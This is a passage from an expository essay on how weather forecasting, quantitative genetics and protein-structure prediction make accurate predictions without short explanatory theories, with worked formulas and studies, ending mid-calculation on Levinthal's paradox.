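In 1969 he argued for a much stricter limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains it with a forecast model that is accurate for seven days and whose only fault is that it cannot represent anything smaller than its grid boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes some of that error. But small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in the newly resolved eddies grow faster than the old ones did. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75, and so on:

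7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the range. Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence also implies a finite limit, but with a different ratio. An eddy of size ℓ turns over in a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so each halving of ℓ multiplies the time by 0.63, and the times for ever-smaller eddies add up to about 2.7 times the first. Lorenz later illustrated this limit with a butterfly whose wings set off a tornado, although the phrase "butterfly effect" is now associated with his 1963 paper.

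Poor prediction does not prove that a theory is missing. Lorenz knew the three equations that exactly governed his 1963 system and still could not forecast it far ahead. A better theory of the weather would not help much if a forecast fails because of errors in the starting state.

The papers are less conclusive about the atmosphere. Lorenz wrote in 1963 that prediction could fail after a few days or a few centuries, and Lorenz (1975) repeated that the theory shows that predictability must decay, but not how fast. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to his 1969 argument, which is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence. Physicists now call the effect spontaneous stochasticity. According to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on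 a logarithmic lattice* (2025), nobody had yet tested for it in the full three-dimensional equations, even on a computer.

Estimates of how far ahead real weather can be predicted come from running a forecast model twice with slightly different starting conditions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, did this with the 9-km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found that forecasts useful for about 10 days would gain up to 5 more if the starting errors were ten times smaller, and that reducing the errors further would add little. However, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts more than errors in the smallest eddies do, and better observations can reduce those large-scale errors.

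Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They took past weather and searched for the starting states that would have led GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, to predict it. With these starting states, GraphCast's forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days. But when they gave the same states to a second network, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults. The result makes a hard limit at two weeks less certain, but forecasters can't use this method to get past it, because the search requires knowing the weather they are trying to predict.

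### What a physical forecast model contains

A modern physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores a few numbers for each box, and uses the equations to calculate their values a few minutes later. Then it repeats the calculation from the new values. The ECMWF model that Zhang and colleagues used had 137 levels, more than 900 million grid points and a time step of 450 seconds. A ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps, or about 1.7 trillion grid-point updates.

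Many clouds are smaller than a box 9 km wide, as are the gusts that mix heat up from the ground. Modellers face the same closure problem as Reynolds did, and they also solve it with assumed formulas, which they call parameterisations. A simple one, from the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist, estimates the fraction C of a box that cloud covers from the box's average relative humidity, RH:

C = 1 − √((1 − RH)/(1 − RH_c))

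RH_c is the humidity at which the first cloud appears, and modellers tune it. If it is 80%, a box at 90% humidity is 29% cloudy and one at 95% is 50% cloudy. The formula accounts for some parts of a box being damper than its average, but no one derived it from the laws of motion.

Convection, in which warm, moist air rises and forms showers, needs a longer set of formulas. A typical scheme first checks whether a parcel of air lifted from near the ground would be warmer than its surroundings and keep rising. If so, it assumes a plume that draws in air from the sides as it climbs, and calculates how much vapour condenses, how much rain falls and how much heat the plume releases at each level. It sets the plume's strength so that the column would become stable over a chosen time, often about an hour. Rain forecasts depend heavily on these formulas. Britain's Meteorological Office produced its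 first useful ones in 1972, when it introduced a model with a detailed set of such formulas, as Lynch recounts.

The model also needs a starting value for every box, and most boxes contain no instrument. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which means correcting a recent short forecast with new observations. Suppose the last forecast put the temperature in a box at 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. A thermometer reads 13 °C, but because it samples only one spot, its typical error as a measure of the whole box is 2 degrees. The best combination weights each by the inverse square of its error:

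10 + [1²/(1² + 2²)] × (13 − 10) = 10.6 °C

The combined value has a typical error of 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source alone.

The method that most large centres adopted, called 4D-Var, does this for the whole atmosphere and over a stretch of time. It searches for the starting state x that minimises

J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))

The first term penalises departures from the earlier forecast, x_b. In the second, yᵢ is the observations at time i, and Hᵢ(x) is what the instruments would have recorded if the model had started from x and run to time i. B and Rᵢ describe the expected errors. A satellite measurement of radiation can correct the estimated wind where nobody measured it, because only some winds would have produced that radiation a few hours later.

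A one-page explanation of why a forecast has rain in Paris next Thursday would have to condense both the starting state and the calculation that follows. The starting state depends on millions of observations and on the previous forecast, which depended on the one before it. The calculation then runs for many hundreds of steps, and the tuned formulas act on the result of each. A forecaster can give a useful reason, for example that a front stalls over northern France, but this describes a stage of the calculation and doesn't explain why the front stalled.

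The reason for a forecast can also stop applying after a tiny change in the starting state. Zhang and colleagues ran two 15-day forecasts from 24 December 2015 whose starting states differed by a tenth of the usual uncertainty. Only one predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, and both missed the cold that reached northern Europe. No short account of the weather on 24 December could explain why only one forecast predicted the American cold, because the two starting states were the same at that level of detail.

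Meteorologists can still use the model to investigate specific causes. They can flatten a mountain range in the model or withhold the data from one satellite, then rerun the forecast to see what changes. They can also calculate which parts of the starting state most affected a particular storm. These methods identify causes one at a time, but they do not yield a theory that a person could have used to predict the storm.

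### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody could explain the forecasts in full, but people came to rely on them because forecasters checked them against the weather every day. The American record of 36-hour forecasts goes back to the 1950s and uses the same score throughout. A score means little alone, so forecasters compare it with the scores of simple methods, such as assuming that the weather will stay as it is (persistence) or match the average for the time of year (climatology). The comparison also shows where to distrust a model. By 2007, ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had shown skill in the tropics but no significant skill for Europe, so forecasters there did not use them.

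Scoring a probability is harder. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not exactly wrong. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure that now has his name. Write p for the stated probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences over N forecasts:

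BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose that it rains on three of the first five days of a ten-day period and on none of the last five, and that three forecasters gave these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Each of the first five days | Each of the last five days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
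| Ben | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Clara | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ben's score, for example, is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²)/10 = 0.12.

Anna and Ben are both calibrated: their probabilities match the observed frequencies. It rained on 30% of the days when Anna forecast a 30% chance of rain, and on 60% of the days when Ben forecast 60%. But Anna only repeated the average, so her forecasts would not help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Clara distinguished the wet spell from the dry one as well as Ben did, but she lost almost all of the advantage by being overconfident.

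In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into exactly these parts:

BS = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, and is 0 for Anna and 0.09 for Ben and Clara. The calibration error is 0 for Anna and Ben, and 0.08 for Clara. A centre can use Clara's past record to correct her forecasts, issuing 60% whenever she says 100%, but it cannot correct Anna's because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

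The score also encourages honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so she cannot improve it by exaggerating or hedging.

Checking calibration takes many cases. Even if a forecaster's 60% is exactly right, chance will typically shift the observed frequency by about 5 percentage points over 100 such days. Forecasters quickly collect that many cases for ordinary rain but never for once-in-a-century floods, so a good record on common weather is only indirect evidence of how well they predict the rarest and most dangerous weather.

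### Ensemble forecasts

To issue a probability, forecasters need to know how uncertain a forecast is, which varies from day to day. In 1992 ECMWF and the American forecasting centre began to run ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If rain falls on Thursday in 20 of 50 forecasts, the raw estimate is a 40% chance. The further the forecasts spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is.

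In October 1987, a storm killed 18 people in Britain, where forecasters had not warned of its force. Researchers later ran an ensemble of forecasts from the data of the time. Some showed a violent storm over southern England, and others showed almost none. An ensemble would have shown forecasters that a disaster was possible, which a single forecast can miss, although they still could not have known whether it would happen.

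An ensemble can understate the uncertainty in a forecast, and forecasters test for this. If the real weather behaves like one more member of a 50-member ensemble, it should fall outside the ensemble's range about 2 times in 51, or 4% of the time. It fell outside the range of early ensembles far more often, because their members started from different states but used the same imperfect formulas for clouds and convection. In 1999 ECMWF began randomly varying the effects of those formulas. Palmer argues that the formulas should include some randomness in any case, because the average state of a grid box does not determine what the clouds inside it will do.

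People can act on a forecast without understanding how the model produced it, but only if its probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If protecting a warehouse against a flood costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of damage, the owner should act whenever the chance of flooding is above 10%. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before they sent supplies. As Palmer describes, they now agree on a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the ensemble's probability passes it.

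### The record of skill

Forecasting centres score predictions of the general weather pattern using the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa (roughly 5.5 km up). They correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the observed ones, and usually call a forecast useful while the correlation stays above 60%. By that measure, Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts at around 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. The range first passed ten days in February 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. Lynch found the same gain of about one day per decade in the older American record. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pace for forecasts of hurricane tracks. In the Atlantic, five-day forecasts in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990.

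*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) attributes the progress to a steady accumulation of science and technology, with few breakthroughs in basic physics. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the northern, because the south is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. Satellites now cover it densely, and the gap has almost closed. Since one global model serves both hemispheres, the southern forecasts must have caught up mainly through better knowledge of the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast.

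Progress has also required far more computing power. The computer that ECMWF used in 2006 was about ten billion times faster than ENIAC. In half a century, faster computers, satellites and better methods extended the useful range of forecasts by about five days. At the same pace, the five further days that Zhang and colleagues think possible would take another fifty years.

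## Genetics since 1918: predicting traits from thousands of small causes

Unlike weather forecasters, who started from known laws of physics, breeders had no laws for how a body grows. Yet by the middle of the 20th century they could predict how much heavier fleeces would be in the next generation of sheep, without having identified a single gene.

The method began in the 1880s, when Francis Galton compared the heights of parents and their grown children. He found that, on average, the children differed from the population mean by two-thirds as much as their parents did. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* gives the example of a couple whose average height is 9 cm above the mean and whose children will average 6 cm above it. After 1900 this smooth pattern seemed to conflict with Gregor Mendel's rediscovered experiments, in which peas were either round or wrinkled. Galton's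 followers and Mendel's argued for years over which kind of inheritance was the important one.

### Fisher's model and the breeder's equation

In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that both were right. He supposed that a great many genes affect height, that each follows Mendel's rules, and that each makes only a small difference. Apart from a constant, a person's height P is then

P = G + E, with G = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

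Here xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the person carries of the height-increasing version of gene i, aᵢ is the height each copy adds, and E is the contribution of everything other than genes. A sum of many small independent contributions follows a bell curve, so separate genes can produce smoothly varying heights.

Fisher then worked with variances (average squared deviations from the mean). Heritability, written h², is the share of a trait's variance that comes from the added-up effects of genes. If people mate at random and relatives resemble each other only because of their genes, the correlation between two relatives is h² times the fraction of DNA they share by descent. With a heritability of 0.8, the correlation is 0.4 for siblings and 0.1 for first cousins. Real populations break these conditions. Tall people, for example, tend to marry tall people. Fisher corrected for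 this in the same paper, as *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* recounts.

The predicted resemblance between relatives does not depend on the number of genes. Suppose genes account for a standard deviation of 6 cm in height and both versions of every gene are equally common. That spread could come from 100 genes that add 8.5 mm per copy or from 10,000 genes that add 0.85 mm per copy, and relatives would resemble each other equally in both cases. The limiting case, with infinitely many genes of infinitely small effect, is called the infinitesimal model. Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2023) state it precisely in *The infinitesimal model with dominance*: the genetic values of a couple's children follow a bell curve around the parents' average, and the width of the curve does not depend on the parents' own values.

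This is a compact theory, and like Kolmogorov's theory of small eddies it covers statistics and leaves out the particulars. Breeders use it in the form

R = h² S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and R is how far their offspring will exceed that same average. Suppose a flock's fleeces average 4.0 kg and a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes whose fleeces average 5.0 kg. Then S is 1.0 kg. If the heritability is 0.4, R is 0.4 kg, and the next generation's fleeces should average 4.4 kg. The other 0.6 kg came from good pasture and other advantages that the parents cannot pass on through their genes. The farmer needs only a set of scales and a record of each lamb's parents.

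The equation does not predict which lamb will have the best fleece, and the heritability has to come from measurements on that flock in those conditions. It also does not predict when selection will run out of variation, which would happen quickly if only a few genes were involved. Breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and after about a hundred generations they had raised the oil content of the kernels from roughly 5% to 20%. That would be hard to explain unless many genes were involved.

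### Genomic selection

Dairy farmers judged a bull by his daughters' milk, so they had to wait about five years for the daughters to grow up and produce some. In the 1990s geneticists hoped to shorten the wait by finding the genes with the largest effects and testing calves for them. They found a few such genes, but most of the candidates accounted for only a very small part of the genetic variance, according to *A comparison of five methods to predict genomic breeding values*.

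Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Michael Goddard proposed in 2001 that breeders should stop looking for important genes and use the whole genome. Their method reads thousands of markers, places where the DNA differs between animals, and fits

yᵢ = μ + Σⱼ xᵢⱼ βⱼ + eᵢ

where yᵢ is the record of animal i, μ is the average, xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of marker j that the animal carries, βⱼ is the marker's effect, and eᵢ is the remainder. Once the effects are known, a breeder can add them up for a newborn calf. The marker itself need not do anything. It is useful as long as it lies close to a DNA difference that matters, because neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to the offspring together.

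With 50,000 markers and 5,000 bulls, there are ten times as many unknown effects as records, so estimating the effects requires a further assumption, as in the closure problem. The simplest is that all the effects come from a single bell curve centred on zero, which *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes as essentially the infinitesimal model. Another is that many markers have no effect and a few have large ones. *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction* (Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues, 2009) presents a faster way to compute predictions under this assumption.

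The method can distinguish between young full brothers, although their pedigrees are identical, because each inherited a different sample of their parents' DNA. It also lets breeders use bulls much younger. In American Holsteins, the average age of the bulls that father the next generation of bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half after genomic selection began. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* calls genomic selection the "crowning achievement" of the statistical approach to breeding, rather than of the approach that looks for the DNA changes responsible for traits.

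### The failure of candidate genes

Medical geneticists took longer to give up on short lists of genes. When reading DNA was expensive, they chose a gene they expected to affect a disease and compared the versions that patients and healthy people carried. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein on which common antidepressants act. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with a short version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and other researchers cited the result thousands of times. By 2013 researchers had published more than 1,500 papers on almost 200 genes in depression, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* found few robust results among them.

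In 2019 geneticists tested the 18 most studied of these genes, following plans they had registered in advance. They used several definitions of depression and samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. The 18 genes were no more connected with depression than other genes were, and there was no clear sign that childhood trauma or other adversity brought out an effect.

The original studies were far too small. The strongest single variant linked to depression by then raises the odds by about 4%. Detecting an effect of that size takes around 34,000 people, but the typical study of genes and stress had 345. Journals also favoured positive results. 96% of new claims about such interactions were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them. The weak evidence looked convincing for about two decades because the biological explanation was plausible.

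Geneticists replaced the stories with a search of the whole genome. In a genome-wide association study, they test each of about a million common variants for a link with the trait. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a million tests of variants with no effect would produce 50,000 false discoveries. They therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only variants with

p < 5 × 10⁻⁸

They also check the results in people outside the original sample. They can apply the rule without knowing what a variant does, and the results that pass it have held up far better than those of the candidate-gene era.

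### Polygenic scores and the case of height

A polygenic score applies the breeders' sum to people:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries, and each β is the effect per copy estimated in an association study. Suppose three variants change height by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5 cm per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.4 cm. Someone with none of the first, two of the second and one of the third scores 2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = +0.1 cm, so the score predicts that the first person will be 0.3 cm taller, other things being equal.

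Height became the standard test case because it is easy to measure and strongly heritable. The first three genome-wide studies together found 54 places in the genome that affect it, most of which nobody had suspected. They explained only about 5% of the variation, as *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* recounts. The list has grown ever since:

| Year | People studied | Places or variants found | Variation in height explained |
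|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | over 50,000 | 54 | 5% |
| 2010 | 180,000 | 180 | 10% |
| 2014 | 250,000 | 697 | 16% |
| 2018 | 700,000 | 3,290 | 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

The last row comes from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), which combined 281 studies. The percentages in the table are for people of European ancestry. The variants' effects in 49,160 Estonians outside the study correlated at 0.93 with the original estimates. The map is nearly complete for common variants in Europeans, since the regions around the 12,111 variants contain almost all of the height variation that common variants can explain. When Yengo and colleagues used about 1.1 million variants instead, roughly ninety times as many, the score explained 45% of the variation in height, only five percentage points more.

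These figures directly measure the size of the explanation. The 12,111 variants, stored as positions and weights, take up about 100 kilobytes, less than a photograph. A computer can easily handle a list that size, but no one could learn it or reason from it, and every shorter list that geneticists tried was less accurate.

Even a score that explains 40% of the variation in height leaves much uncertainty about one person. Among adults of the same sex, height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Knowing the score reduces that to 7 × √0.6 = 5.4 cm, so the 95% range around a prediction narrows from about ±14 cm to ±11 cm. Galton's method of averaging the two parents' heights does as well without any DNA, explaining about 44% of the variation in a study by Yengo and colleagues. The score still adds information because it differs between siblings, while their parents' heights are the same. Parents'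 heights and the score together explained about 55%.

### The missing heritability

In 2008 geneticists could explain 5% of the variation, while family studies put heritability at 80%. People called this embarrassing gap the missing heritability, and *Beyond Mendel* describes the same disappointment across many traits. Possible reasons included variants too rare for the tests to detect, genes whose effects depend on each other, and family estimates that were too high because relatives also share a home.

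Part of the answer was that the variants existed, but their effects were too weak to pass the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. Geneticists can estimate the total contribution of such variants without identifying any of them. They take thousands of unrelated people, measure how similar each pair's DNA is, and check whether the more similar pairs are also closer in height. Common variants together accounted for 40 to 50% of the variation in height, about the level that the 2022 list eventually reached.

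The rest required complete genomes. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of estimate to 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It included 40 million variants, down to those that appear in one out of every 10,000 copies of the genome. Averaged over 34 traits and diseases, the variants captured 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points and rare ones for 20. For height, the DNA-based heritability was 0.71 and the family-based one 0.88, so about a fifth was still missing.

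*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both camps in the dispute accepted the study as decisive but disagreed about who had won. The answer depends largely on which estimates the study is compared with. The average heritability across the 34 traits was only 0.28, and *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that two other methods, applied to other data, also gave about 0.3. Twin studies have given an average nearer 0.5, though for a different and much broader set of traits. Someone who trusted the twin studies can say that the DNA accounts for nearly all the heritability estimated from the UK Biobank families, while a sceptic can say that the twin estimates were always too high.

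The result limits prediction, because no sum of variant effects can explain more of a trait's variation than its heritability, however large the study. It also leaves less room for complicated interactions between genes, since adding up separate effects already recovers most of the heritability estimated from family studies.

### Other populations, and brothers and sisters

About three-quarters of the people in the 2022 height study had mainly European ancestry. The 12,111-variant score explained 40% of the variation in height among Europeans but only 10 to 20% in other groups, including about 11% among people with African ancestry. Yet the underlying biology seems largely the same across groups. More than 85% of the variants that Yengo and colleagues detected in the other groups closely matched one they had found in Europeans, and effect sizes were similar.

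The likely cause is the use of markers. Suppose a DNA change adds 1 cm to height. In one population, 90% of the chromosomes with a certain marker also have the change, and so do 10% of those without the marker. The marker will then appear to add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 cm. In a second population with a different history, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the same marker appears to add only 0.2 cm, although the change itself still adds 1 cm. A score built from markers therefore depends on which pieces of DNA tend to be inherited together in the people studied, and it includes no warning for users who apply it to someone of different ancestry.

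A marker can also predict for the wrong reason within one population. If families in one region are both genetically distinct and well fed, variants common in that region will appear to make people tall. Geneticists correct for ancestry, but small remaining errors in the same direction add up over thousands of variants. Several papers had reported that natural selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. In 2019, two teams found that most of this evidence disappeared when they took the variants' weights from the more uniform UK Biobank. For schooling and reasoning tests, Wainschtein and colleagues found that the standard ancestry correction was also insufficient, and they had to add data on people's birthplaces.

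Comparing siblings is a better test. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, and siblings share their parents, ancestry and usually their home. If a score still predicts which sibling is taller, region and upbringing cannot be the reason. Yengo and colleagues found that their score explained about 33% of the height variation between siblings, so most of its accuracy reflects the effects of DNA. When Laurence Howe and colleagues ran the association studies within families in 2022, the estimated effects shrank by about 10% for height and by nearly half for years of education. The part of the education effect that disappeared came from sources such as ancestry, the choice of partners, and the homes that parents provide.

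A score for education could therefore predict well while being about half wrong as an account of what a person's own DNA does. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this error, because the test sample has the same confounding as the training sample. Geneticists found it because meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, randomises which of a parent's gene variants each child inherits, much as an experiment would.

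### The omnigenic model

In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for why so many variants affect one trait. They divided genes into a small set of core genes, which affect the trait directly, and a large majority of peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing how active the core genes are. The genes in a cell form a densely connected network, so almost any gene that is active in the relevant tissue will have some influence on the core genes. They called the model omnigenic, meaning that all genes are involved.

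Many weak influences can together outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a trait has 10 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and a variant in a peripheral gene shifts the trait one-twentieth as far as a variant in a core gene. Each peripheral gene then contributes only 1/400 as much variance as a core gene. But all 10,000 together contribute as much as 25 core genes would, which is 25/35, or about 71%, of the total.

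Simpler traits provided some support for the idea. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* examined levels of substances such as urate, whose main pathways biochemists already knew. It found the core genes, but also a very large number of other variants that contributed. This makes it harder to explain the long lists of variants for diseases such as diabetes by saying that those diseases combine several separate processes.

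Critics, among them Naomi Wray and Peter Visscher, replied in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than a split into core and peripheral genes implies. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* summarises the complaint that the model oversimplifies and directs too much attention to the search for core genes. The model is also difficult to refute, because nobody has an independent list of core genes for most traits. If a supposed core gene turns out to have little effect, one can always reclassify it as peripheral.

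The height data count against the most literal reading, that a large enough study will implicate every part of the genome. Yengo and colleagues found nearly all of the effect of common variants in about 21% of the genome. The variants also clustered near genes that cause severe disorders of skeletal growth, with 25 separate signals around one of them, *ACAN*. But 21% of the genome is still hundreds of millions of DNA letters.

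The omnigenic model has some of the properties of a theory, since it implies where the strongest and weakest effects should lie. But the weights in a polygenic score can't be derived from it, so researchers who accept the model would still have to measure 5.4 million people to estimate them. The model is mainly useful as a brief account of why a full explanation of a trait must be long. If the model is right, the 12,111 numbers can't be reduced to a simpler principle, because they depend on the wiring of the whole cell.

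### Models that read DNA

A polygenic score doesn't show why a variant matters. It also has no weight for variants that were not in the study, such as a mutation never before seen in anyone but the patient. Over 98% of human genetic variation lies outside the parts of DNA that encode proteins. Changes there may affect when a gene is active or how the cell cuts and joins the gene's RNA copy. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict these effects from the DNA sequence.

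Enformer, which DeepMind published in 2021, reads about 197,000 DNA letters and predicts how active the genes in that stretch are in various tissues. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, AlphaGenome, which reads a million letters and predicts 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement for human DNA, many of them letter by letter. These measurements include gene activity, where proteins attach to DNA, and where the cell cuts and joins RNA. One type of layer in the network detects short patterns, and another relates distant parts of the sequence. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without it and subtracts one prediction from the other.

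AlphaGenome beat the best competing model in 22 of 24 tests on stretches of the genome held back from training, and matched or beat the competition in 25 of 26 tests on the effects of variants. One of the variant tests used variants known to change a gene's activity in human tissue. When each model was limited to its most confident predictions, so that 90% had the direction of the change right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and its predecessor Borzoi covered 19%. AlphaGenome also correctly identified that a three-letter change in a type of leukaemia creates a new attachment site for a protein that switches on a nearby cancer gene.

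The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in 2025. Its developers trained it only on DNA, using about nine trillion letters from across the tree of life, to predict the next letter in a sequence as a language model predicts the next word. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters at once. A mutation that makes a sequence look much less probable to the model is likely to be harmful, since evolution has tended to remove such changes. For variants of *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer, the developers reported more than 90% accuracy in separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. Researchers have also found features inside the model that match known parts of genes.

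### Where the sequence models fail

The models are much worse at predicting how gene activity differs from one person to another. Enformer could predict which of two genes is more active in the liver, but in 2023 two teams found that, for many genes, it got the differences between people backwards. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compared AlphaGenome with Enformer on 300 genes, using DNA and gene activity from up to 953 people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with the measurements in 72% of gene-tissue pairs. Enformer's did so in 45%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

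Simple statistical models did better than either. Shen fitted a separate one for each gene and tissue, using other people's DNA and measured gene activity. The comparison favours the simple models because they had data on the differences they were predicting. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, suggest that this is the main reason for the gap. The large models were trained mostly on one reference genome, so their data showed how thousands of genes differ from each other but not how versions of the same gene differ.

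Training on personal genomes only partly helps. In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) trained an additional network on the internal representations of five DNA models, including the smaller Evo 2, using the DNA and gene activity of 50 people. For genes in that training set, the best version predicted differences between new people about as well as a linear model fitted to each gene. No version was reliable for other genes, and the best one's accuracy stayed close to zero even when the researchers raised the number of people to 250. AlphaGenome, which they tested without extra training, also had only modest correlations. Evo 2 was at some disadvantage because they gave it at most 64,000 letters of DNA at a time. Still, a model that had learned the general rules of gene regulation should have been able to apply them to a gene without having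 seen it in different people, and none of these models could do so consistently.

Another group of networks learns from measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Drug developers would like to use them to predict what happens when they switch off a gene, a "what if" question of the kind that can be answered with Newton's law but not with a table of past positions. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on the effects of altering one gene or two. None beat the deliberately simple methods used for comparison. For two genes, one such method adds the effects of altering each gene alone, much as Fisher added the effects of genes in 1918.

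Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, reached a similar result at the drug company Pfizer. *Systema* found that on ten datasets even an average over all the altered cells did about as well as established models. Cells often react in some of the same ways to very different interventions, so a model can score well by predicting the common reaction without predicting anything specific to the altered gene. The large models do better on some newer measures, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the question as open. Until it is settled, a researcher who wants to know what an untested gene does has good reason to switch it off in the laboratory and observe the effect.

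## Protein structure since 1961: from the folding principle to AlphaFold

A gene that encodes a protein specifies only the order of the amino acids in a chain. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, and a typical chain is a few hundred amino acids long. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health showed that a chain can fold into its working shape without outside instructions.

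They used ribonuclease, a cattle enzyme that cuts up RNA. It is a chain of 124 amino acids. Eight of them are cysteines, which pair up to form four chemical bridges that hold the enzyme's shape. The researchers unfolded the chain with urea and broke the bridges, which stopped the enzyme from working. Then they removed the urea and left the solution in air so the bridges could form again, and the enzyme recovered its full activity. Eight cysteines can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored only about 1% of the activity. *Inactivation and reactivation of ribonuclease A studied by computer simulation* points out that the solution also contained no additive that could have helped the chain fold correctly.

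In *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1973) drew from this work the principle that a protein in its normal surroundings settles into the shape with the lowest free energy (its energy, adjusted for the disorder that heat causes), and that its sequence determines that shape. Biologists later found exceptions. Many chains need helper proteins to keep them from clumping in a crowded cell, and a few working shapes do not have the lowest free energy. But the principle holds for most small proteins, so biologists knew what they had to calculate.

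### Levinthal's count

In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, pointed out how many shapes a chain could take. Suppose it has 100 amino acids and each can sit in three positions relative to its neighbour. The number of shapes is

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

A chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, but real proteins fold in seconds or less. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. The exact numbers matter little; Karplus (1997) used 10⁷⁰ shapes and got an even longer time. According to a letter in The Scientist, the 1968 paper usually cited for this calculation does not contain it. Levinthal did not think proteins search at random. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a 2023 review, he thought neighbouring amino acids form stable pieces early on, which greatly limits the shapes left to try.

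Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed how weak the guidance can be. Suppose each amino acid has one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong one costs an extra energy U. Heat constantly jostles the chain with a typical energy kT, and a position that costs U is less likely by a factor of e^(−U/kT). The effective number of shapes to search is then

(1 + 2e^(−U/kT))¹⁰⁰

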